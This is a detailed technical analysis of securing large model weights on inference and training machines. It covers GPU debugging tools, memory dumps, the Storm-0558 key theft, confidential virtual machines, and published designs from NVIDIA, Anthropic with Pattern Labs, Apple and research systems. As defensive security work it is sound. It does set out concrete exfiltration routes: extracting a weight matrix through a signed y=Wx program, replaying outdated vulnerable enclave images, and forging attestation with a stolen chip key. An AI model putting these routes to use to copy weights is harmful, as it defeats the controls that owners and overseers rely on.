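A *profiler* measures where a program spends its time. NVIDIA's Nsight Systems and PyTorch's built-in profiler record which GPU programs ran, when and for how long. PyTorch's profiler can also record tensor shapes. The reports contain no weights, but they can reveal much of the model's architecture. The person who starts the profiler chooses the output file, and an owner can choose not to install Nsight on the machine.

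Nsight Compute examines individual GPU programs through *performance counters*, circuits that count events such as memory reads. A GPU can count only a few kinds of event at once, so the tool often runs the same program several times. It saves a temporary copy of the GPU memory that the program can access, and before each new run it restores whatever the program changed. The copy may include weights, but the tool's report contains only measurements. NVIDIA's driver normally reserves the counters for administrators.

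PyTorch's *memory snapshot* lists the address and size of each block of GPU memory and the code that requested it, but not the contents, so it doesn't contain the model's weights. It is off by default, and the program that turns it on chooses where to save the file. However, PyTorch writes the snapshot in the pickle format, so opening one from a compromised machine in Python carries the same risk as opening an old checkpoint.

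### Freezing and restoring a GPU process

Some operators freeze a running process and restore it later, to move it to another machine or avoid a slow start. NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint tool pauses the GPU work and copies the process's GPU memory to host memory. CRIU, an open-source Linux tool, then writes the whole process to disk, by default in the current directory.

This captures everything in the process, including any keys and passwords, which a planned training checkpoint would not contain. If an operator freezes all eight workers, it captures all 200 GB of weights. CRIU normally requires administrator rights or a specific Linux privilege, so an owner can leave both tools out of the software image and withhold the privilege.

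### Storm-0558 and the missing crash dump

The best-known case of a suspected leak through a crash dump involved a signing key. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, with links to China, broke into mailboxes at 22 organizations, including the US State Department. The group had obtained a Microsoft key from 2016 and used it to sign false login tokens. In September, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) gave this account of the theft:

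1. A system that signed tokens crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump.
2. The dump should not have contained the key, but a timing error let it through.
3. Microsoft's scanners failed to notice the key.
4. Staff moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which had internet access.
5. The group took over the account of an engineer who could open the dump.

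Microsoft no longer had logs that could show the theft, but called this the most probable route.

In March 2024, Microsoft added a correction saying that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. The timing error had affected whether a dump could leave the signing environment, not whether the dump contained the key. Microsoft still thought that operational errors had let the key leave that environment and that the group had found it in a debugging environment.

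The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board examined the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses, including a malicious insider and a quantum computer, and still didn't know how or when the group got the key. According to the Board, Microsoft realized soon after publishing the September account that it was inaccurate, but corrected it only after the Board asked repeatedly.

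The case therefore does not establish that a crash dump leaked a key. Even a company as large and experienced as Microsoft had no rule in 2021 against moving dumps out of its most protected environment, a practice it now prohibits. Because Microsoft retained its logs for only a short time, it could neither confirm its explanation nor rule it out.

### Debugging in confidential computing

If the host's administrator dumps the memory of a confidential virtual machine, the file contains only ciphertext. But the virtual machine's own kernel can still write a plaintext core dump to whatever storage the machine uses.

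NVIDIA's H100 has three modes, which NVIDIA describes in its introduction to confidential computing on the chip:

| Mode | Protection | Performance counters |
|---|---|---|
| CC-Off | None | Available |
| CC-On | Full | Disabled, because they could leak information |
| CC-DevTools | Disabled, though programs run as they would in CC-On | Available |

In CC-On mode, the GPU's internal firewalls block tools such as Nsight Systems, and NVIDIA's functions for timing GPU work become inaccurate, according to an NVIDIA operations guide (2025). This makes it harder to explain slowdowns like those Verma and Drean measured. The guide doesn't list GPU core dumps among the unsupported features, so an owner would need to check whether they still work in this mode.

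The host selects the mode, and the GPU applies it at the next reset. An owner who doesn't trust the host has to check the mode through attestation before releasing a key.

Development modes for CPU enclaves need the same check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if an enclave in debug mode can decrypt the weights, someone can probably decrypt them outside the TEE as well. In debug mode, Amazon's Nitro Enclaves report zeros in place of the code's fingerprints, which reduces this risk because a key-release rule that expects the real values rejects the request.

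### Can operators do without memory dumps?

Operators of large training runs object that their jobs fail too often to give up these tools. Meta's Llama 3 paper reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, the 64-GPU cluster would have an interruption about every 33 days, and a single eight-GPU inference node about every nine months.

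These figures are weaker evidence for memory dumps than they seem. Meta attributed about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and automation handled the rest. Kaichao You notes that hardware errors don't trigger a GPU core dump unless a particular GPU thread caused them. An operator usually needs to know which part failed, and can then replace it and resume from a checkpoint.

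Software errors are a stronger reason to collect dumps. A GPU often reports an error late, so PyTorch attributes it to whatever operation it is running at that point. When vLLM's developers added support for the GLM-4.5V model, an error message pointed to the code for communication between GPUs. A GPU core dump showed that the fault was in the program that encodes the positions of tokens.

Finding the faulty program doesn't require the weights, however. Kaichao You tested this with a small model built to write far beyond the end of an array. A dump without GPU memory still contained the faulty program's name and the unusually large number of thread blocks it had launched, which was enough to find the line responsible. For harder cases, Kaichao You recommends reproducing the error in a minimal example, which engineers can do on a machine without valuable weights.

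Engineers can also replay a failure with random numbers in place of the weights. This should reproduce most invalid memory accesses, because they usually depend on the tensors' sizes, not their values. It works less well for a mixture-of-experts model, where the weights determine which experts each token uses. It may also fail to reproduce numerical errors, such as a training run that suddenly diverges. To diagnose those errors, the owner could analyse the real weights inside the protected environment and release only summaries, such as the number of invalid values in each layer.

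An owner can therefore switch off memory dumps by default, even in training, and enable them only for the few faults that need them. An inference node needs them even less, because it can restart from fixed weights. Apple has even removed remote shells from its inference machines.

| Field | Operating-system tools | GPU tools |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Linux defaults, as documented by Debian | CUDA 13.3 for core dumps; operations guide of November 2025 for confidential mode |
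| Published line count | No published count | No published count |
| Closed binaries | None | Nsight tools and the driver's debugging code: no published size |
| Suppliers | The Linux kernel, kdump and CRIU projects; the distribution's dump-collecting service | NVIDIA; the GDB project; the PyTorch project |
| Class | Privileged code; direct handler while copying weights | Debuggers and profilers: privileged code. Core dumps and cuda-checkpoint: direct handlers while copying weights |
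| Presence | Both, unless the owner removes them | Both, unless the owner removes them; the need is greater in training |

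## Inference designs that trust less software: NVIDIA, Anthropic and Apple

Even with memory dumps and debuggers switched off, millions of lines of code on an inference node can read the weights. NVIDIA, Anthropic and Apple have each published a design that removes some of that code, or some of the people who run the machines, from the trusted computing base (TCB). NVIDIA puts the whole inference server inside a confidential virtual machine. Anthropic's design leaves the server outside and protects a small loader instead. Apple built its own operating system for inference and left out most of the tools administrators normally use.

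### NVIDIA: the whole server in a confidential virtual machine

NVIDIA's reference architecture, last updated in June 2026, is for a company that wants to run its model in a customer's data centre without letting the customer copy the weights. The customer owns the machines and has administrator rights on them. The model company supplies the disk image for a confidential virtual machine, encrypts the weights and sets the conditions for releasing the key.

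A node starts in roughly these steps, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*:

1. The model company builds and signs the image, and gives the key and the release conditions to a key-management service.
2. The customer's staff switch on the GPU's confidential mode and start the virtual machine from the image.
3. A verifier sends the virtual machine a random number that it uses only once. A program in the virtual machine collects signed reports from the CPU and the GPU that include this number, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
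4. The verifier compares the reports with approved values. It rejects unexpected firmware, a changed image or a disabled security feature.
5. The key-management service sends the key into the virtual machine over an encrypted channel.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the inference server starts taking requests.

In the version NVIDIA tested, the security company Fortanix provides the verifier and the key-management service, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*. The test machine had eight GPUs with 96 GB each, so the 200 GB example model would fit. The host runs Ubuntu Linux and the usual Linux hypervisor software, KVM and QEMU, but not the NVIDIA driver, which is inside the virtual machine.

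| Component | In the TCB for weights? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Host kernel, hypervisor and administrators' tools | No | The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory |
| Storage and network | No | They carry only ciphertext |
| Virtual firmware and guest kernel | Yes | They run inside the virtual machine |
| NVIDIA driver, CUDA libraries and GPU firmware | Yes | They move the weights or control the GPU |
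| Inference server, PyTorch and their packages | Yes | They load the weights and compute with them |
| The CPU maker's confidential-computing firmware | Yes | It keeps the host out |
| Verifier and key-management service | Yes | They decide which machine gets the key |

This design reduces the number of people who can read the weights more than it reduces the amount of code that can. A node that used to run vLLM directly on the machine's own operating system had one Linux kernel that could read the weights, and it still has one, inside the virtual machine. vLLM's 620,000 lines and PyTorch's 1.5 million are inside too, for a total of about 2.1 million lines before counting the kernel or NVIDIA's closed code. One person reading 1,000 lines a day would need 9.6 years to read them. An owner who was already renting virtual machines gains more, because the host's kernel and hypervisor can no longer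 read the weights either.

The list of suppliers may even get longer, because an ordinary node doesn't need Fortanix's services, the virtual firmware (from the open-source project TianoCore) or the part of AMD's or Intel's firmware that isolates virtual machines.

In return, an administrator with full rights on the host can no longer read the weights from memory or disk. This matters a great deal when the administrator works for someone other than the owner of the weights.

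#### What NVIDIA leaves out of its threat model

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes vulnerable inference code inside the virtual machine. The 18 code-execution flaws in vLLM's advisories therefore remain as dangerous as before, because an attacker who exploits one can run code inside the virtual machine, where the CPU decrypts memory for any program that reads it. The threat model also excludes a malicious image, a dishonest administrator of the key-release service, side channels and physical attacks.

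A firewall could stop such an attacker from sending the weights out, and in the tested set-up the virtual machine connects only to Fortanix and a few approved addresses. But NVIDIA gives the customer control over outgoing traffic, so a model company that suspects the customer can't rely on the customer's firewall. It would also have to restrict connections within the image, which NVIDIA makes it responsible for securing.

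NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes an image that contains little besides the inference server, its GPU libraries and the start-up and attestation code, with remote login switched off. Any change to the kernel, the drivers or the server changes the fingerprints in the attestation report, and the model company has to approve the new ones before the node can get its key. After a security bulletin like NVIDIA's in September 2026, which listed 98 driver flaws, every affected image has to be patched and approved again.

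The company must also withdraw the old fingerprints. Otherwise an attacker could start the old image, let it receive the key and exploit the flaw that the new image fixes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "bring your own vulnerable enclave".

#### The container version

NVIDIA's second architecture is for Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers among machines. It uses Kata Containers, open-source software that runs each group of containers in its own small virtual machine. A minimal start-up program replaces the usual one, which leaves an attacker less to exploit. But the virtual machine also needs an agent to manage the containers and a component to receive secrets, and both add code next to the weights.

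The agent enforces a fixed policy that can block commands from the host, such as a request to open a shell in the container. Environment variables from Kubernetes remain untrusted unless the owner delivers them as sealed secrets. An environment variable can switch on GPU core dumps, and the inference server can't override it, so the owner should fix the values of such variables in the image or the policy.

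### Anthropic: a small loader that acts as an accelerator

In 2025 Anthropic outlined a way to take the inference server out of the trusted computing base. A small loader runs in a separate virtual machine and appears to the server as an accelerator. The server sends it data and programs as it would to a real accelerator, but the loader accepts only programs signed after a review.

The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic gives principles for such a loader. The loader should work with any model, which means it needs few updates. It should contain no secrets, because anyone with the image could extract them, and it should communicate with the outside only through one predefined channel.

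Combining these principles with the virtual accelerator gives a sequence like this:

1. The inference server has the encrypted weights but not the key, and it cannot reach the real accelerator.
2. The server passes the encrypted weights to the loader.
3. The loader sends an attestation report containing a temporary public key to the key-management service. The service checks the report, encrypts the decryption key with that public key and returns it.
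4. The loader decrypts the weights and puts them in the accelerator's memory.
5. For each batch, the server supplies the input and chooses a program. The loader checks the program's signature and runs it on the accelerator.
6. The loader returns the program's output to the server.

An attacker who takes complete control of the server can read the weight files only as ciphertext. The attacker can't copy the accelerator's memory back to the host, because the loader has no command for that, and can't run a program that copies weights into its output, because the program would have no valid signature. The attacker can still send ordinary requests, as any customer can. If all this holds, vLLM, PyTorch and their packages are no longer in the TCB for weights, and the secrecy of the weights depends on the loader and the signed programs.

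#### The signed programs have to be large enough

The argument breaks down if the signed programs are too small. PyTorch normally sends an accelerator one operation, or a few combined operations, at a time. Suppose one signed program multiplies a weight matrix *W* by an input *x* and returns

*y* = *Wx*.

An attacker who can choose *x* can use this to extract *W*, even though it looks harmless and a reviewer might well approve it. Setting one entry of *x* to 1 and the others to 0 makes *y* equal to one column of *W*, so 10,240 such inputs return every weight in a 10,240 × 10,240 matrix. The attacker could send them all as one batch. A simple memory-copying program would be just as dangerous if the server could give it the address of the weights.

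The signed program therefore has to run the whole forward pass, from the input tokens to the next token, and keep all intermediate results on the accelerator. The loader, not the server, has to control which memory each program may read and write. If the model is split across several accelerators, activations must also move between them without passing through the server.

#### The compiler, the driver and the reviewers

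A compromised compiler could add an instruction that copies weights to the output. Reviewers would not see it, because they read the source code rather than the compiled code that the accelerator runs. Moving the compiler to a separate build machine removes it from the inference node, but it remains part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest three ways to check that a compiled program matches its source: reproducing the build, analyzing the binary, or using a binary that a third party has already checked. Reproducible builds expose a compromised build machine, but not a compromised compiler that everyone uses. For NVIDIA GPUs, these shared tools include NVIDIA's closed assembler.

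The loader needs a driver to control the accelerator. With an NVIDIA GPU and NVIDIA's standard software, the loader's virtual machine would need a Linux kernel, the kernel-mode driver and the closed-source user-mode driver. The loader itself might be small, but the privileged code around it would be much the same as in NVIDIA's design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that a TEE covering a whole virtual machine includes the operating system and its services, and that a leaner TEE would avoid this.

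If an accelerator has no confidential mode, the white paper requires either the CPU or the hypervisor to block other virtual machines from accessing the accelerator. Using the hypervisor for this puts it back in the TCB. The weights also cross the bus to the accelerator unencrypted. The white paper says this approach "is not airtight".

A signature shows only that someone approved a program, not that the program is safe, as the LiteLLM attack demonstrated. Anyone who can approve a program for the loader, or steal the signing key, can get the weights. Engineers also regularly write new accelerator programs to support new models and make old ones faster, so reviewers would face regular pressure to approve changes quickly. The white paper recommends that all parties be able to read the source code that handles the weights, and that no party build it alone.

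| Component | In the TCB for weights? |
|---|---|
| Inference server, PyTorch and their packages | No, if they have neither the key nor direct access to the accelerator |
| Storage and network | No |
| Hypervisor | Only if it controls access to the accelerator |
| Loader and signed programs | Yes |
| Operating system and driver in the loader's virtual machine | Yes |
| Accelerator firmware | Yes |
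| Compiler and build machines | Yes, although they run elsewhere |
| Reviewers, signing key and key-management service | Yes |

The loader still improves considerably on NVIDIA's design. The trusted software no longer includes the code that parses requests from the internet and changes every two weeks. The remaining code changes less often and is less exposed to input from outsiders, although the driver and firmware are still closed-source.

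#### Where the key should be

The key-management service matters as much in this design as in NVIDIA's. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it.

| Place | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own service | Convenient, and may already support attestation | The provider, or an intruder in the owner's administrator account, could change the release policy |
| A machine that belongs to the model owner | Nobody at the cloud provider can edit the policy | The owner has to build the service, secure it and check attestation reports correctly |
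| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, because many TEEs have no permanent storage |

According to the white paper, RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require the third option. The white paper also suggests keeping the service offline except when a node has to decrypt weights. This suits inference well, because a node that runs for weeks needs the key only once.

#### Research, not a documented product

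The white paper presents design principles and a reference design. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) describes it as the result of a research collaboration. A later survey in *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper about another inference design, found no published binaries or source code from Anthropic. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic runs its own models behind such a loader. They also can't check how small the loader would be, and small size is its main advantage.

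### Apple: an operating system for inference only

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the service that has run Apple's larger models for iPhones, iPads and Macs since 2024. Apple designed it to protect users' requests, including from Apple's own staff. Several of its methods would also help keep the model's weights secret, although that is not one of its goals.

The original servers use Apple's own chips and an operating system made from parts of iOS and macOS. Apple left out remote shells, interactive debugging and general-purpose logging. Only audited logs and measurements of a predefined type can leave a machine. Apple wrote a new machine-learning stack for the service. The layers that control inference and assign work are in Swift, a programming language that prevents many memory errors.

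A server runs only code on a list that Apple has signed for that server. Nobody can extend the list while the server is running, and the operating system blocks programs from generating new machine code. PyTorch's run-time compiler would not work under this rule, so engineers have to compile everything in advance. Because of these restrictions, the attestation report covers all the code that runs on the server, unlike a report from an ordinary vLLM node.

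| Feature | Effect on users' data | Effect on weights |
|---|---|---|
| No remote shell or debugging tools | Staff cannot read requests | Staff cannot copy weights with these tools |
| Only signed code, and none generated at run time | Nobody can add a program that records requests | Nobody can add a program that copies weights |
| Only predefined logs and measurements | Requests don't end up in logs | Weights and keys don't either |
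| Separate address space for the first handling of requests | Limits what a malicious request can reach | The same, if the weights are in another process |
| Deletion after each request | Leaves no data to steal later | None, because the weights stay loaded |
| Routing that cannot single out a user | An attacker with one server sees few requests | None, because one server may hold the whole model |

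The last two rows reflect a difference between protecting user requests and protecting weights. A user's request is on a server only briefly, and any of thousands of servers might receive it. The weights are on every server that runs the model, so a thief can pick the least protected one. Apple's privacy design assumes that an attacker might break into a few servers and limits how much user data they would see, but breaking into a single server could be enough to steal the weights.

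Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out another limit of deletion. A service can promise to keep no data only for inference, because training retains data in the model.

#### Publishing the software

Apple publishes the software image of every production version within 90 days and lists its fingerprints in a log that nobody can change without detection. A user's device sends requests only to servers whose attestation report matches the log. Apple also offers tools for running the software on a Mac, publishes some of the security-critical source code, and pays researchers who find flaws.

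A model owner could use the same method for weights by releasing the decryption key only to logged software. To run a modified version, an insider would then have to put it in the log, where others could find it. But attackers could also search the published images for flaws. Publishing them would probably still benefit a model company overall, because honest researchers could examine the software only if it were published, whereas a state-backed group might get it anyway.

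One such researcher found a path traversal in Apple's service, an error that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) described the flaw in July 2026, and the finding earned a $150,000 reward. Even a purpose-built operating system from a single company can contain serious mistakes, though publishing the software gave an outsider a chance to find this one.

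*OpenPcc* notes that outsiders can't rebuild the images from source. They can confirm which binary a server runs, but they have to analyse it to find out what it does. *OpenPcc* also objects that Apple both runs the service and makes the chips used to attest it. That is a fair concern for a user who doesn't trust Apple, but it matters less for the model weights, since Apple owns them. For protecting the weights, having one supplier for the chip, firmware, operating system and machine-learning code is an advantage, because every other design in this section involves considerably more suppliers.

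#### From one supplier to four

In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google's machines. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a combination of NVIDIA GPUs, Intel CPUs with confidential virtual machines, and Google's Titan security chip. Apple is also keeping its own servers running, according to InfoQ (2026), and the Google version started as a preview that was to gain its full protections over the summer.

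Apple and NVIDIA disagree about whether a confidential virtual machine removes the need to trust the host. NVIDIA treats the host as untrusted and excludes it from the trusted computing base. Apple uses the same NVIDIA technology but still counts everything from the firmware through the host's operating system to the application as trusted, because it does not want to depend on the virtual machine alone to stop an attacker with privileged access to the host. The host's software therefore has to meet the same rules on publication and administrator access as the rest of the trusted software. Google Cloud and Apple developed an open-source host stack to make this possible.

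Apple's approach requires inspecting more code, but it is safer for an owner who expects attacks from the most capable states. An attacker who breaks the virtual machine's protection can do much less with an inspected host that has no remote shells than with an ordinary one.

The Google version also keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. A model owner could copy this design directly. The inference server would need the machine holding the keys only when it loads the weights, and an attacker who broke into the server later would find no key there.

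### OpenPcc: a similar service on ordinary hardware

*OpenPcc* presents an open-source prototype of a service like Apple's, intended for anyone to run on hardware they can buy. The prototype runs vLLM 0.8.5 in a confidential virtual machine with an Intel CPU and one H100. It serves a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, or about 16 GB of weights.

The user's client encrypts the prompt, a gateway forwards it without being able to read it, and the inference node decrypts it. The client must verify that the key it encrypts with belongs to the node described in the attestation report. So that it can, the node creates a key pair at startup and includes the public key in its request for a report. Intel's attestation service checks the CPU and GPU together and signs a report containing a hash of that key. If someone substitutes another key in transit, the hash won't match and the client stops.

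The loader in the white paper's design receives the key to the weights in much the same way.

#### What the protection costs

Getting a report takes about 2 seconds, but a node does not need a new one for every request. The client's own checks take 1.53 milliseconds. If *n* requests share a report, the average cost of attestation per request is

2,032 ms ÷ *n* + 1.53 ms.

The prototype can answer about 41 requests a minute, one at a time, if each answer has 128 tokens. With a new report every five minutes, *n* is about 206 requests per report, and the overhead is about 11 milliseconds per request. With 1,000 requests per report, the overhead falls to 3.6 milliseconds per request.

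The designers then compared the complete system with the same service running unprotected, using 16 combinations of prompt length (32 to 1,024 tokens) and batch size (1 to 64).

| Measurement | Effect of protection |
|---|---|
| Time to the first token, median of the 16 combinations | 6.7% longer |
| Worst case: one short prompt | 28.9% longer |
| Largest batch of the longest prompts | About 0.8% longer (2,722 instead of 2,700 ms) |
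| Speed of the following tokens, median | 3.8% slower |

These figures are close to Asad and Grunseid's for inference, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* gives 98% of normal performance. The prototype's comparison leaves out the slowdown from its gateway, because the unprotected service also used the gateway. For the largest batch of long prompts, the gateway reduced speed from 63 to 26 tokens per second for each request. Most of that loss comes from how the prototype passes messages, so a better gateway could avoid it. The tests also began after the model had loaded, so they don't measure how long a node needs to receive and decrypt 200 GB.

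#### What the prototype does not yet do

In its comparison of seven systems, *OpenPcc* gives itself full marks on all seven criteria. Two of those marks are for features it lists elsewhere as future work: a relay that hides users' addresses and an image that others can rebuild exactly. The public log of fingerprints is also still to come, as is support for several GPUs, without which the 200 GB example model would not run on it.

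Some of its checks are too lenient for valuable weights. The client accepts a CPU whose security status is "out of date", which means the machine may lack fixes for known flaws. Its list of checks includes a fingerprint for the virtual firmware but none for the kernel or the inference server, even though the paper's security analysis relies on detecting changes to both. A model owner would have to tighten these checks before releasing a key.

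The paper also concludes that the virtual machine's TCB is small enough to audit, which is hard to accept for a machine that runs Debian Linux, NVIDIA's driver, PyTorch and vLLM. Removing the shell and remote login, as the paper proposes, makes the machine harder to attack, but nearly all of the code that reads the weights remains. *OpenPcc* shows that a small team can assemble confidential inference from standard parts with a modest slowdown. For protecting weights, the design has the same weakness as NVIDIA's reference architecture, because the TCB still includes the whole inference server.

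### Physical attacks and side channels

All these designs rely on the hardware to keep outsiders away from protected memory. Attackers can try to get around this protection in two ways. In a *physical attack*, they use access to the machine itself, for example to connect a probe between the processor and its memory. In a *side-channel attack*, they infer secrets from the effects of a computation, such as how long it takes or which memory addresses it uses, without reading the data directly.

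NVIDIA's reference architecture does not cover side channels or physical attacks, and its container documentation tells customers to use physically secure data centres. This advice suits a model company that rents machines from a large cloud provider. It helps much less in the case NVIDIA designed the architecture for, where the machines are in the customer's own building and the customer is one of the parties the model company wants to keep out. For SL4, RAND asks for a TEE with protection against physical attacks, so a node whose design excludes them falls short of that level.

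Apple does more to secure the hardware. It photographs the components of its own servers in high resolution before sealing the servers, fits a tamper-detection switch, and checks the machines again when they reach the data centre, with an outside observer present. For the machines at Google, it keeps a permanent record of every piece of hardware in the service.

Side channels are probably less of a threat to the weights than to users' prompts. A model without separate experts reads all its weights in the same order for every request, whatever their values, so the pattern of memory accesses reveals the architecture but little about those values. Extracting 200 GB through small timing differences would also take a very long time.

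Keys are a much better target because they are short. The most damaging key to lose is the one a chip uses to sign its attestation reports. An attacker who had it could forge a report for an unprotected machine, and a key-management service that trusted the report would send that machine the key that decrypts the weights. The attacker might not need access to the owner's machines, since the signing key from any chip of an accepted type could work. An owner can reduce this risk by releasing keys only to individually registered machines and by requiring reports from two manufacturers. Apple has this second requirement on Google's machines for components that could leak users' data.

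ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still considers it a useful additional layer that can make attacks from the host harder. Owners should also protect the encrypted files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can keep stolen ciphertext until a key leaks or someone breaks the encryption, and that later updates to the inference node cannot protect that copy.

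## How small an inference stack has been made

NVIDIA's confidential virtual machine and Anthropic's loader both run an operating system and a GPU driver alongside the weights. Several research groups have built systems in which one or both of these layers need not be trusted, and some of these systems have no host computer. Most date from 2021 to 2024 and ran small models on one chip. To be useful for weight security, they would have to work for the 200 GB example model, spread over eight H100s and serving many users at once.

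### Distrusting the operating system and driver: Honeycomb

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) keeps AMD's GPU driver but does not trust it. The driver runs in its own virtual machine, above a small monitor that inspects everything the driver sends to the GPU. For example, the monitor blocks the driver from giving one application access to another's GPU memory. A second monitor, in the application's confidential virtual machine, lets the application launch only GPU programs that a *validator* has approved.

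The validator reads the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It works out a formula for every memory address the program can use. Suppose a program has 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes one 4-byte number. Thread *t* of block *b* writes to

*base* + 4 × (256*b* + *t*).

The largest offset is 4 × 32,767 = 131,068 bytes. If *base* is at least 131,072 bytes before the end of the permitted region, every write stays inside it. The validator proves this once, and the monitor only has to check the value of *base* at each launch. If a program reads an address from memory, the validator can't determine it in advance, and the developer has to add a check that runs on the GPU.

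| Trusted part of Honeycomb | Lines |
|---|---|
| Validator | 12,299 |
| Monitor in the application's virtual machine | 9,839 |
| Monitor beneath the driver, with its virtual machine | 9,376 |
| Runtime library for the Rust language | 50,864 |

Mai and colleagues report a total of 82,738 lines, 360 more than the sum of these parts. They compare this with about 1.5 million lines for the Linux kernel and AMD's driver combined, which makes Honeycomb 18 times smaller. Including the 397,000 lines of ROCm, AMD's GPU software outside the kernel, would raise the ratio to 23.

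The protection barely slowed language models. BERT, with 110 million parameters, ran about 2% slower, and fine-tuning a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 took no longer. Other programs ranged from 11% faster to 27% slower. The work also exposed five security errors in AMD's driver, which its developers have since fixed.

However, the count of 82,738 lines leaves out code that must be trusted to keep weights secret. Honeycomb protects applications from each other and from the host, but it doesn't protect an application's data from the application itself. PyTorch and the inference server therefore stay in the trusted computing base (TCB). The application's Linux kernel apparently does too, because it runs at the same hardware privilege level as the application. The monitor also passes AMD's signed firmware to the GPU without examining it.

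Moving Honeycomb to eight H100s would take a lot of new work. The validator works on the machine code of one AMD consumer GPU, and the researchers had to reconstruct that GPU's start-up sequence from a recording and the open-source driver. Much of the equivalent NVIDIA software is closed-source. vLLM's attention programs also access the KV cache through a table of addresses, which requires extra checks.

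The validator could be more useful inside a loader like Anthropic's, where it could confirm that a program writes only to permitted memory. It would still approve a program that returns *Wx* to an attacker who chooses *x*, because that program also writes only to permitted memory.

### Replaying recorded GPU commands: GPUReplay

A GPU's software stack is large partly because it has to handle unpredictable work, such as games. A neural network usually runs the same GPU jobs every time. Park and Lin (2021), in *GPUReplay*, used this to replace the whole stack with a recording and a small program that plays it back:

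1. A developer runs the model once on a trusted machine with the full software. A recorder in the kernel driver logs each access to the GPU's registers and copies the GPU's commands and programs from memory just before each job.
2. The developer feeds in random numbers as input, and the recorder searches the copies for them to find out where the input goes.
3. On the target machine, the replayer loads the recorded commands, inserts new input and repeats the register accesses in the same order. It waits for the GPU wherever the original driver had to wait.
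4. The replayer copies the output from GPU memory.

AlexNet, an image-recognition model, needed 45 GPU jobs and about 8,500 register accesses. In tests on a phone-class Arm GPU and a Raspberry Pi 4, inference times ranged from 68% shorter to 15% longer than with the original software.

The original stack on the Arm chip had a framework of 500,000 lines, a closed-source 48 MB runtime library and a 45,000-line driver. A replayer of about 1,000 lines replaces them in TrustZone, the TEE on Arm chips, but it still depends on TrustZone's operating system, OP-TEE, which has 300,000 lines. The Raspberry Pi version needs no operating system. Its 4,000 lines, or 50 KB of compiled code, handle everything from starting the processor to managing memory, though it still runs on top of the board's firmware.

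The trusted computing base for the weights still includes the full GPU stack, but that stack runs on the developer's machine. The replayer checks which registers and memory a recording uses but not what it computes, so a malicious recording could copy weights into the output.

A recording also fixes the shape of the input, but an inference server receives prompts of different lengths and groups them into batches of different sizes. vLLM already handles varying batch sizes by recording GPU launches for a set of sizes and padding smaller batches to fit, although it relies on NVIDIA's driver to replay the recordings.

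Other obstacles are more serious. The replayer runs one job at a time on one GPU, but the eight H100s have to compute together and exchange data. By default, the GPU model and firmware must match the recording exactly, so each firmware update could require new recordings. In confidential mode, an H100 also sets up new session keys at every start, so the replayer would have to encrypt its own traffic instead of repeating recorded bytes. Park and Lin think replay can work on discrete GPUs such as the H100, but expect more complex interactions and larger recordings.

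Later systems for phone-class chips were mostly larger, in exchange for more flexibility. *Safe and Practical GPU Acceleration in TrustZone* (2021) kept the replayer, which was 30 KB, and ran the GPU stack on a cloud machine during recording. In *ASGARD*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025) objected that a replayer can run only tasks it has already recorded. They put the chip maker's unmodified, closed-source driver into a protected virtual machine and cut the machine's image to 17.4 MB, with almost no added delay. *TZ-LLM* (2025) runs language models in TrustZone using llama.cpp, a popular open-source engine. It puts only a small part of the accelerator's driver in the TEE, without kernel privileges, and adds 364 lines to the untrusted Linux kernel outside.

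### Letting the accelerator decrypt: Ascend-CC and ITX

If the accelerator decrypts the weights itself, the host computer never has them in plaintext. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, did this on a Huawei Ascend 910A, a data-centre AI chip, by changing its firmware and the software around it:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and the compiled programs for each operation, using a key agreed with the chip.
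2. The untrusted host, which runs PyTorch, copies the ciphertext to the chip and asks it to run the model.
3. The firmware cuts off the host's access to that memory. It then checks that the programs are the owner's and in the right order.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in place and runs the model.
5. The chip encrypts the output and lets the host read only that.

This also addresses the main weakness of small signed programs. The host can't request a single matrix multiplication, because the chip runs the whole sequence and doesn't release the intermediate results. However, the published protocol doesn't describe a check on the addresses each program reads from and writes to, and a host working with a dishonest customer could try to exploit that.

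The slowdown was generally below 0.1% for Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters when they processed one request at a time. It reached 16% for a model with 125 million parameters on very short prompts, because the fixed overhead was large compared with the computation.

This design excludes PyTorch and the host's kernel and driver from the TCB. The TCB still includes the chip's firmware, which contains a small Linux kernel on the chip's control processor. Dhar and colleagues give no line count for the firmware, so the TCB could still be large.

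The output is a score for each possible next token, encrypted for the customer. Someone with the customer's key has to choose the token and send it back, so a 500-token answer could take 500 exchanges unless the firmware chose the tokens. An owner who wanted to protect only the weights could let the host read the scores, and an ordinary server could then choose the tokens. Memory is a bigger problem, because the chip has only 32 GB. The example model would need at least seven chips, and the design covers only one.

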